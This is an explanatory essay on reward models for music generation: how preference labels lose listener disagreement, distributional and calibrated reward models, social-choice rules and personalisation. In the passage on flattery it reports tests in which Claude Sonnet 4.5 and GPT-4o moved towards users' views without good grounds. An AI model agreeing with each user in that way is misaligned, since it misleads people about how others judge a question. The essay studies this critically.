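Developers already use these scores to change what generators produce. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), researchers used TuneJury to train a small generator and raised its average score from −0.39 to 0.53. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the higher-scoring clip a 72% chance of winning a comparison. But this is TuneJury's own prediction, and only new votes could show whether listeners agree. TuneJury's researchers also provide scores for 219,020 existing clips on their project page, which shows how many would pass a chosen minimum, but they warn that they haven't validated this kind of filter.

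### Whose taste the scores reflect

The datasets preserve little of the disagreement among their judges.

| Labels | Judges | Judges per item | What remains of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues, preference | Website users | Normally 1 per pair | No vote shares |
| Cideron and colleagues, sound quality | Selected raters | 3 per clip | The model learns only the average |
| Ma and colleagues, human labels | 31 annotators | 1 for most pairs | Confidence ratings, and repeat votes on 492 pairs |
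| Ma and colleagues, machine labels | Qwen3-Omni | 1 model, asked twice | Inconsistent answers removed |
| Kim and colleagues | Users, crowd workers and musicians | Varies by dataset | One result per pair, with ties kept |
| Wang and colleagues, main models | A vocal coach | 1 per performance | None |

A reward model trained on such labels could learn a taste that nearly everyone shares, that of a majority, or that of the particular people who voted. Tests of TuneJury give some evidence of a shared taste. Kim and colleagues retrained the model without each dataset in turn, then tested it on the one left out. Accuracy fell from 72% to 69% on MusicPrefs, from 67% to 62% on AIME and from 91% to 82% on SongEval. The model therefore kept roughly 70% to 90% of its advantage over guessing when tested on judges it hadn't learned from. Some of the loss may also come from having less training data.

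The preference these groups share may mostly be for better generators. On AIME, ranking the generators by their average TuneJury score gives almost the same order as ranking them by votes, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people probably prefer a polished song to one full of glitches, whatever their taste. If newer generators are closer in quality, this preference would help less, which may partly explain why accuracy fell so far in February and March.

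Another small test suggests that the choice of judges matters. Two of TuneJury's makers judged the same 30 pairs from Music Arena. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the public's votes on only 19 and the other on only 21. The two researchers may share a taste that differs from the public's, or Music Arena's users may have voted less carefully. Thirty pairs are too few to be sure the difference is real.

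Most likely, these models learn a widely shared preference when one song is clearly better made, and rely more on the majority taste of their own judges when songs are similar in quality. For TuneJury, crowd workers from AIME supplied 71% of the training pairs, so their taste would have the most influence. Best-of-N sampling compares several outputs of the same generator. These are likely to be closer in quality than songs from different generators, so the choice may depend heavily on who the judges were.

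Researchers could test this by asking two groups, such as website users and crowd workers, to judge the same pairs of songs from a single generator, with many votes per pair. If both groups favoured the same songs by wide margins, that would indicate a shared taste. If both favoured the same songs only narrowly, the reward model would be learning a majority taste. If they favoured different songs, what the model learned would depend on which group the developer had recruited.

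The data would also need an anonymous ID for each listener and some repeated pairs, to show whether the same people are consistently in the minority. CMI-RewardBench has 492 pairs with repeat votes, but they average only about two votes each, too few to estimate how listeners divide over any one pair.

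## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A single-score reward model can't distinguish listeners who hardly care which of two songs they hear from listeners who have strong preferences but split evenly between the songs. Researchers have tried to preserve this kind of difference by replacing the single score with a distribution of scores, a set of reward functions that rank outputs differently, or a generative model that can produce a different score each time it runs.

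### A distribution of scores for each output

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, also proposed distributional preference learning. In its mean-and-variance form, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each output, which together define a bell curve of scores. The predicted chance that song A beats song B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

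$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, as with a Bradley-Terry model.

Listeners' choices can reveal the spread of their scores, even though nobody reports a score. Suppose that a mild song and a divisive song both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 respectively. Listeners compare each of them with a weak song, whose mean is −1, and a strong song, whose mean is 1, both with standard deviations of 0.5.

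| | Beats the weak song | Beats the strong song |
|---|---|---|
| Mild song | 92% | 8% |
| Divisive song | 69% | 31% |

The divisive song loses to the weak song more often than the mild song does, but it also beats the strong song more often. A Bradley-Terry model that gave the mild and divisive songs the same score would predict the same results for both.

The categorical form replaces the bell curve with probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. It could give the waltz a 50% chance of a low score and a 50% chance of a high one, which a bell curve can't do. To predict a comparison, the model adds up the probabilities of every combination in which A scores higher, then adds half the probability of a tie.

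Both forms treat the two draws as independent, although one listener's opinions of two songs usually aren't. Suppose everyone likes song A slightly more than song B, but some people love this kind of music and others can't stand it. Each song's scores vary widely between listeners, yet everyone chooses A. Independent draws from two wide curves would often put B ahead, so training has to narrow the curves to fit the unanimous choices. The learned spread may therefore be much smaller than the spread of listeners' ratings of each song.

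Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on invented options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth the same to everyone. Each option of 0.8 or above was worth either a lot or nothing, with equal probability, and the model correctly gave these options a wide spread of possible values.

The researchers then used a dataset of chatbot answers in which annotators had chosen either the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. Mixing the two kinds of label should create hidden context, but at first it didn't, because the prompts revealed which question the annotators had answered. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel half the data according to the other question. They measured the effect with

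$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, with the rest coming from the spread within each answer. Hidden context should lower it.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
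| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The fall in the last row shows that the method can detect a conflict between two very different questions, but not that it can detect disagreement among people answering the same question, which is the usual situation with music. The categorical figures may be lower partly because the researchers gave that model a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities.

### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

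If we double every mean and every standard deviation in the example of the mild and divisive songs, all four percentages stay the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Fang, Han and colleagues prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that the same is true of any positive factor, and that adding a constant to every mean also leaves the percentages unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that the divisive song's spread is four times the mild song's, but not whether that spread is 2 points or 200. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

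Annotators usually compare outputs made from the same prompt, so the means and spreads for each prompt could have their own scaling factor without affecting any predicted choice. A developer could still rank songs by how much they divide people if one unknown scale applied to every prompt, but the ranking could be wrong if the scale varies between prompts. A model might give wide spreads to all the songs for "sad piano piece" and narrow ones to all the songs for "workout music", even if listeners disagreed equally about both. The network's shared parameters make such differences less arbitrary, but the comparisons don't rule them out. These differences also make $r^2$ harder to interpret when it covers many prompts. In the categorical form, only the order of the ten scores affects the predictions, so the choices provide no evidence that the scores are evenly spaced.

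Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors, which are coarse labels of an output's absolute quality, such as bad, normal and good. Two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, separate the three labels. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that an output's score reaches each threshold, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them. The mean and standard deviation are then

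$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

Suppose 84% of listeners rate a song 4 or higher and 50% rate it 6 or higher. Then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 6. If 98% had rated it 4 or higher, $z_1$ would be about 2 and the standard deviation about 1. The proof assumes a bell curve, though. For the waltz, half the ratings reach both thresholds and the other half reach neither, so $z_1$ equals $z_2$ and the formula divides by zero.

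Fang and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as the data grow. The smaller of the two datasets, comparisons or anchors, limits how fast this happens. In simulations with known means and spreads, the model with anchors recovered both. It did better than an otherwise similar model without anchors even when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

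The researchers also tested on four real datasets of chatbot answers with several votes per pair. They generated the anchors with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or DeepSeek language models acting as judges. After training on one of the datasets, MultiPref, the model with Skywork anchors chose the better answer 82.1% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors. But on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, ahead of the mean-and-variance model both without anchors (57.7%) and with anchors from one of the DeepSeek judges (58.2%). When trained on two of the other datasets, the Skywork version beat Bradley-Terry on PPE-P by about two points.

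Part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgement. A fairer comparison would give the Bradley-Terry model the same extra labels. More importantly, a machine judge's single score doesn't show how widely people disagree about an answer. The proof requires the anchors and the choices to come from the same distribution of opinions, but here they didn't. The anchors did make the predicted spread less dependent on the predicted mean, but that doesn't show the spread matches human disagreement.

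### Emotion ratings as anchors

Music emotion datasets contain the kind of absolute labels that Fang and colleagues had to generate. Emotion ratings could therefore serve as anchors, though this is an inference from their mathematics, not a published result. For example, a developer could train a model on MusAV's valence comparisons and use as anchors the shares of DEAM listeners who rated each song's valence at least 4 and at least 6. Because several people rated each song, these anchors would reflect human disagreement, which one machine's score can't.

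The ratings and comparisons would have to measure the same thing. Valence ratings, for example, can't fix the scale for comparisons of how much people like songs. Some listeners' habit of giving high numbers would also widen the spread of ratings but cancel out of the comparisons, so the developer should first subtract each listener's average if that listener has rated enough songs to estimate it. Small samples would also make a single song's estimated spread very rough. With ten raters, a true share of 84% has a typical sampling error of about 12 percentage points.

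Anchors also can't supply information that is missing from the audio. The failed DEAM experiments suggest that audio may not be enough to predict which songs listeners disagree about. If so, a model with perfect anchors could learn how much listeners disagree on average, but it would have to predict about the same spread for every new song.

### A set of reward functions

A developer can avoid the question of scale by keeping several reward functions, each of which ranks every song. Suppose ten reward functions each score songs A and B, and listeners split six to four in favour of A. The set matches the listeners if six functions score A higher and four score B higher. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this property pairwise calibration in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

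The functions can have unequal weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. For songs $a$ and $b$, the set's predicted share is the total weight of the functions that score $a$ higher:

$$\hat p(a,b) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)].$$

If $p^*(a,b)$ is the true share of people who prefer $a$, a set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of outputs is at most $\varepsilon$. On the example pair, a set that split five to five would have an error of 0.01, while a single function that picked A would have an error of 0.16 because it in effect predicts a unanimous vote.

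In the earlier three-song example, a single-score model predicted that 58% of listeners preferred B to A, when only 40% did. Two weighted reward functions can match every vote. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the songs A, B, C, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A.

Real audiences have more than two opinions, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. This is because if we choose $k$ listeners at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 listeners, the expected error is at most 0.01, so at least one set of 25 must have an error that low. An error of 0.01 means missing the true share by about ten percentage points, and the bound holds for any number of people and songs.

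The theorem shows that a good small set exists, but not how to find it when the developer doesn't know anyone's full preferences. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set from the vote shares unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of seemingly hard problems can be solved efficiently. This is true even with a single prompt and exact vote shares.

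The researchers add one reward function to the set at a time. The first learns from the vote shares. For example, if 60% of the votes favoured A over B and the first function ranks A higher, the set predicts 100% for A, which is 40 points too high. The next function is trained on such errors, which pushes it towards B, and the researchers then readjust all the weights. Pairs with large remaining errors have the most influence on each new function.

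Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight functions for each of four datasets and compared them with the best possible single function, which always picks the majority's choice. Sets of two to four functions had a lower calibration error on new prompts than that function, and the improvement levelled off at around six.

| Dataset | Average votes per pair | Average share who chose the majority option |
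|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 10, all from reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 | 84% |

The single function is a weak baseline when people are closely divided. A set of two equally weighted functions that contradict each other on every pair would always predict a 50% split, without having learned anything. It would still have a lower error than the best single function whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The result for Reddit summaries is more convincing because always predicting 50% would do clearly worse there. A stronger baseline would be a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, which can also predict close votes.

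The functions within each set also ranked outputs differently, with the smallest differences on Reddit summaries. But a function in the set needn't correspond to any real person or group. Suppose half the listeners rank three songs A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. Listeners then split evenly on every pair, as they would if half ranked the songs B, A, C and the rest C, A, B. Yet the song nobody ranks first is B in the first audience and A in the second. A set could therefore match every pairwise vote and still be wrong about which songs anyone would choose first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that learning this would require asking people to choose from longer lists.

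They also prove a limit on how much weight outliers can have, because a well-calibrated set could contain extreme functions. A function is an outlier if it disagrees with people more than $\beta$ times as often as the best possible function does, plus an allowance for calibration error. Outliers can have a combined weight of at most $1/(\beta-1)$, and removing them makes calibration worse by a limited amount. This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, even the best function disagrees with annotators 37% of the time. If $\beta$ is 3 or more, no function can be an outlier, because it would have to disagree more than 100% of the time. For smaller values, the theorem allows outliers to have over half the weight. Removing outliers could also discard the views of a small group of listeners who consistently hear music differently.

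### Drawing scores from a generative model

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) generate scores with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. During training, they add random noise to a recorded rating, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a representation of the text by reducing its squared error. To produce a score, the trained network starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different scores, and they usually draw 32 scores to estimate the distribution.

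Squared error averaged the waltz's ratings to 5 in the earlier example, but here it can preserve both groups of ratings. When a number is almost all noise, it could have started as either a 2 or an 8, so the network's best estimate of the original rating is about 5. Once most of the noise is gone, a value near 7 almost certainly came from an 8 and a value near 3 from a 2, so the network moves each number towards the nearer of the two ratings. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether the distribution should have one peak or two.

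The main model learned from 569,000 examples with scores for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Absolute scores avoid the scaling problem, but about 240,000 of the examples come from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by an AI model rather than by people.

A second version learned from 273,000 comparisons. The researchers gave every preferred answer an artificial score of 0.5 and every rejected answer −0.5, and also trained the model to rank the preferred answer higher. These artificial scores can create peaks that have nothing to do with disagreement. If everyone agreed that a group of similar songs was mediocre, the songs would still get 0.5 when paired with bad songs and −0.5 when paired with good ones, so the model could learn two peaks from the pairings alone.

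Wang and colleagues tested the main model on HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers. The researchers compared the model's scores with each answer's ratings using several measures, including Wasserstein distance and L1 distance. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted scores would have to move to match the ratings, and L1 distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each rating. Lower values mean a closer match on both.

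| | Helpfulness, Wasserstein / L1 | Correctness, Wasserstein / L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 / 0.907 | 0.846 / 1.006 |
| The same overall distribution for every answer | 1.030 / 1.012 | 1.019 / 0.994 |
| One predicted score | 1.032 / 1.407 | 0.995 / 1.386 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closest on both measures. For correctness, it was closest by Wasserstein distance, but using the same distribution for every answer gave a slightly lower L1 distance. These comparisons don't show that diffusion is better than a simpler distributional model, because the researchers didn't test one that predicts a separate bell curve for each answer.

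The model also predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, 55.5% of those with larger differences, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But the signal is weak. These figures imply that about 53% of the answers with several predicted peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 35% of the others, so a developer who used the peaks to find divisive answers would be wrong about almost half of those flagged.

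The predicted spread also depends on settings that the researchers chose to improve accuracy at picking the best answer. One setting, guidance, exaggerates the influence of the text. A guidance value of 1 would follow the learned distribution, but the researchers used 7, which raised accuracy from 57.6% to 65.6%. Removing the noise in 100 steps instead of ten should have followed the learned process more closely, but it reduced accuracy to 49.4%. The sampled scores are useful for ranking answers, but their spread isn't a direct estimate of how people's opinions vary.

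### Disagreement or ignorance

As in the DEAM experiments, a predicted spread can reflect either disagreement between people or the model's uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to represent only hidden context, so its spread would remain even with unlimited data. With limited data, the model has no separate output for its uncertainty. If its training data contain no polkas, it may still predict a narrow range of opinions about one. The diffusion model has the same limitation, since drawing more scores gives a more precise estimate of the distribution it has learned but doesn't show whether that distribution is right.

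Pairwise calibration has a similar problem. The reward functions learn to disagree on pairs that divided the annotators, but on unfamiliar songs the eight networks might disagree only because they generalize differently. None of the three designs by itself separates human disagreement from uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

A developer could separate them approximately by training several copies of a distributional model, each on a different random sample of the data. If copy $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the total variance of the combined prediction is

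$$\mathbb{E}_m[\sigma_m^2] + \mathrm{Var}_m(\mu_m).$$

The first term estimates disagreement between people, and the second estimates uncertainty in the model itself. If five copies all predict a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 for the waltz, the terms are 9 and 0. If they predict means of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for the polka, each with a standard deviation of 1, the terms are 1 and 2. Copies trained on the same annotators' ratings can share the same mistakes, so the second term may be too small.

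This calculation also requires the model's copies to use the same scale. Two copies trained only on comparisons could predict every choice identically even if one had means and spreads twice as large as the other's. The calculation would then count the difference between their means as ignorance, although they had learned the same thing. Anchors or absolute ratings would prevent this, but the first term would still combine lasting differences between people with temporary errors.

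## What a system should do when people disagree

Suppose a model has correctly learned that half of all listeners hear a certain piano song as sad and half hear it as peaceful. A music service that uses the model still has to fill in the song's mood field and decide whether to play the song when someone asks for sad music. Both decisions require someone to choose whose judgement counts and how much, because the split among listeners doesn't settle them.

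*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The theory could help them choose who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. Developers who train a standard reward model have already chosen a rule for combining preferences, roughly the Borda count, often without realising it. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model can combine preferences in a desirable way and still produce a generator that doesn't reflect them. If listeners prefer one song to another by six to four, a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions matches that split exactly, but developers must still decide whether the system should play the preferred song every time or six times in ten.

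### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a system can reflect people's differing values. The definitions were meant for language models, but they also work for music.

An Overton-pluralistic system gives all the reasonable answers together. It is named after the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Such a system might describe the piano song as "sad to many listeners, peaceful to many others", and leave out "furious" if almost nobody hears it that way. If the developer sets the bar for "reasonable" too low, the description will give fringe readings the same weight as common ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support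 each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier method needed a group of models and another model to merge their answers. Overton pluralism suits descriptions better than playback, because a speaker can play only one song at a time and the nearest equivalent is a shortlist of songs.

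A steerable system gives the answer that fits a stated perspective. It might call the song sad for people who follow the lyrics and peaceful for people who don't. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steering, so a service that puts the song in Anna's sad playlist but not in Ben's is steerable too.

A distributional system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half of that population calls a song sad and half calls it peaceful, the system gives each answer half the time. This is useful to a researcher who wants simulated listeners for a pilot survey. It would be strange in a website's mood field, where each visitor would see one word picked at random and no sign that listeners disagree. The developer also has to choose the population, and for a general-purpose system there is no obvious choice.

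### Four rules and three songs

A service that has to pick a song needs a more specific rule. Suppose ten people rate each of three songs from 1 to 9 by how much they would like to hear it.

| | Lively song | Gentle song | Mournful song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six listeners | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Four listeners | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Each of four common rules leads to a different outcome. The last two columns show how much each group likes what it hears, averaged over many plays when the rule involves chance.

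| Rule | What plays | Six listeners | Four listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Lively | 9 | 2 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | Gentle | 6 | 6 |
| Random, in proportion to first choices | Lively 60%, mournful 40% | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Separate choice for each person | Lively for six, mournful for four | 9 | 9 |

Choosing the song with the highest average rating means accepting that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Playing the lively song instead of the gentle one gives six people 3 extra points each and takes 4 points each from four others, so the total rises by 2. Adding up these gains and losses only makes sense if a point means the same to everyone, which is doubtful when listeners use rating scales differently.

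The worst-off rule puts the least satisfied people first, however few they are. It would still choose the gentle song if the lively song had 999 fans and one opponent. Researchers who study recommending items to groups call this rule "least misery", and *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (2015) lists it as one of two popular rules, alongside adding up everyone's ratings.

Choosing a song at random in proportion to votes treats everyone as having an equal claim to decide. But in this example it gives both groups less on average than the gentle song would, because a compromise that is nobody's favourite never gets played.

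Choosing music separately for each person treats listeners as the authority on what they hear. This approach does best here by a wide margin, but each listener needs headphones.

In Mezei and Eickhoff's *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups* (2017), 26 groups of three listened to songs from their lists of favourites while playing the card game Uno. Each person rated every song from one to five stars, and the group then agreed on a joint rating. The average of the three ratings predicted the joint rating best, with a mean squared error of 0.59, compared with 1.64 for the lowest of the three. The lowest rating is bound to be too low if groups tend towards the average. The two were much closer at ranking the songs, where the average scored 0.94 and the lowest rating 0.92 (1 is perfect).

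Averaging is not necessarily fair just because groups tend to do it. The experimenter saw pairs with similar taste override the third member of their group, and one participant who had privately given a song five stars accepted a joint rating of three without objecting.

### Training for the worst-off group or for proportionality

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language models. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains her choices, retrains each model on its annotators' choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

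In their larger experiments, GPT-4 served as the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size. Judged by the minority's preferences, chatbots trained with the worst-off rule beat the original chatbot in 56% to 60% of comparisons across three datasets, while chatbots trained with a single reward on the ten-to-one data won 45% to 46%. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the typical error is about seven percentage points, but the minority gained on all three datasets and the majority lost nothing.

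The majority was no worse off, which suggests that the groups' wishes were fairly compatible. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. But a lively song can't also be mournful, so a music service would more often have to give one group less of what it wants to satisfy the other.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality instead. If training makes a system always produce the choice of a narrow majority, a tiny shift in opinion can reverse its output. Exact proportionality requires knowing what share of people rank each option first. Pairwise votes don't always determine that share, so the researchers use an upper limit on it. Anyone who ranks a song first will choose it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest vote share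 in any pair.

In the example, that limit is 60% for the lively song and 40% for each of the other two. Dividing each limit by their total, 140%, gives the lively song a 43% chance of being played and the others 29% each. The gentle song gets a chance although nobody ranks it first, and the lively song and the third song each get about 71% of their proportional share.

The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the standard method's choice to a random film 78% of the time, but at least one film that some people ranked first had no chance of being chosen. With the new rule, people preferred the choice to a random film only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share on average. A developer can adjust the rule to fall between these results, but can't get both the higher preference rate and the higher minimum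 share. A rule that always picks the option that beats every other head-to-head gives a minority's favourite no chance.

### Learning what one user wants

A separate choice for each person requires a reward model that adapts to the person. Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, estimates a user's preferences from a few of her choices. One network, the encoder, reads those choices and produces a probability distribution $q$ over a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarises her taste. A second network scores each output using $z$. If she chose A over B, training raises

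$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry model with a score that depends on the user. The second term keeps $q$ close to a fixed starting distribution $p$, so that the encoder doesn't infer too much from a few answers. Training requires knowing which choices came from the same annotator. An anonymous ID is enough, and the method doesn't use names or demographics.

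Comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's scores, so the researchers instead rewarded robots according to the predicted chance that the user would prefer an outcome to a random alternative. This reward runs from 0 to 1 for every user and is in effect a separate Borda count for each. They also chose the questions that would reveal most about $z$, and the robots performed as well with half as many questions. Gómez-Cañón and colleagues had a similar aim when they asked new listeners about divisive songs.

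The language tests used simulated users. With two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, the method predicted choices 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%. But the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two users, that left only pairs on which they gave opposite answers, so a model that uses the same scores for both users can't average more than 50%. The test therefore shows that the encoder can tell users apart, but not how much it would help on ordinary data. The method still beat the ordinary model when a quarter of the user's answers were flipped at random, which is encouraging for music because listeners often contradict themselves.

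Many datasets don't record who made each choice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presented P3L, a method that can work without this information. A network turns each recording of a simulated robot or vehicle into a list of numbers. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the chosen one's, then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction, and its opposite, is a possible preference, such as driving faster or slower. A new user answers some comparisons, and P3L gives the most weight in her reward to the directions that best explain her answers.

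The crowd's votes may contribute less to this than it seems. Reversing a vote flips the sign of a difference, which affects the main directions only by changing the average difference. If the crowd is evenly divided, that average is close to zero, and the directions mostly describe how the recordings vary. Most of the information about preferences would then come from the new user's answers. For music, this suggests a developer could find useful directions from the songs alone, though nobody seems to have tested that.

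In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted the robot to do a different task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choices and how often the trained robot did what the user wanted.

| Possible tasks | Variational preference learning | P3L without IDs | P3L with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% predicted, 36% done | 90% predicted, 33% done | 100% predicted, 83% done |
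| 3 | 51% predicted, 13% done | 83% predicted, 24% done | 84% predicted, 80% done |
| 4 | 52% predicted, 10% done | 72% predicted, 5% done | 78% predicted, 66% done |

With three tasks, P3L predicted choices almost equally well with and without IDs, but the robot succeeded 80% of the time with them and only 24% without them. A reward can rank recorded examples correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Personalised music generators could have the same problem, so researchers should also have users judge the songs these generators produce after training.

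Variational preference learning did much worse here than in its original tests. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to posterior collapse, a known failure in which $z$ stops carrying information about the user.

### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods start from choices between options, which can make people seem more divided than they are. In the three-song example, the votes split six to four on every pair. If the service instead asked which songs each person would be happy to hear, and everyone accepted songs they scored 5 or higher, all ten would accept the gentle song.

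Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked this kind of question about chatbot answers in Malaysia. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one answer. Training on a single winning answer per prompt would discard the other acceptable ones. In the paper's example, Malaysia's independence can sensibly be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia took its wider form.

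On 79% of prompts, a majority of participants approved several answers. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had been independent and random, with a 65% chance of acceptance, the figure would still have been about 80%. It therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers and doesn't show that they shared particular interpretations. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a question about workplace solidarity over Gaza, participants accepted both practical career advice and an answer that weighed principle against career.

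Chua and colleagues also found that majorities accepted the answers in all three positions about equally often, but picking one winner per prompt made position A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 41% of prompts had no unique winner. They don't propose a new training method, but their results suggest that a system should ask about acceptability before forcing a choice, at least when a service is looking for a song that everyone finds acceptable.

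### Prejudice, flattery and shared decisions

A system that matches a population's answers will also reproduce its mistakes and prejudices. If a fifth of listeners call rap songs threatening because of who performs them, a distributional system will do so a fifth of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest first limiting the system to reasonable answers. That helps, but if popularity decides what counts as reasonable, a common prejudice would pass the filter, so someone has to exclude it on other grounds. It is better to separate what the system predicts from what it outputs. A researcher studying prejudice against rap needs an accurate estimate of how many listeners apply the label, and a music service can use the same estimate without repeating the label to its users.

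Personalisation can also hide disagreement between users. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a chatbot can express a wide range of views across all its users while agreeing with each of them. If it agrees with Anna that a song is gloomy and with Ben that it is warm, neither learns that anyone hears the song differently. The researchers want chatbots to state the limits of a view, point out real disagreement, and change position in response to reasons rather than insistence. In small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view without good grounds. The researchers concede that people disagree about what counts as a good reason.

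For music, this objection is stronger for some tasks than others. Anna is the best authority on whether a song makes her sad, and a system can reasonably choose songs for her on that basis. But if she asks what a song expresses, a system that only repeats her view misleads her about other listeners. A system could use her ratings to choose her playlist and still tell her that half of listeners find the song peaceful.

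Some choices can't be personalized. A café plays one song to everyone in the room, and a film has one soundtrack. Over an evening, the café could alternate, playing six lively songs and four mournful ones in every ten, so each group gets its share without relying on chance. Or it could play gentle songs throughout and avoid the songs either group dislikes. The film's director can't alternate during the closing scene, and has to decide whether a large group's delight is worth a smaller group's discomfort.

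Even a fully personalised service needs some common rules. Sorensen and colleagues favour systems that users can steer in many directions within an acceptable range, but individual users can't each set that range. If a song generator's users disagree about whether it should write lyrics that praise violence, the developer has to set one limit for all of them. People who object to such lyrics may care about the limit even if they never hear them.

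## Whether an emotion label shows what a person values

A music service might correctly predict that Anna will rate the slow piano song 3 for valence and still not know whether she wants to hear it. Getting from her rating to her values takes an argument with four premises:

1. When Anna labels a song, she reports how it strikes her.
2. How songs strike her shows which ones she prefers.
3. What she prefers shows what she values.
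4. Lessons from disagreement over music carry over to disagreement over values.

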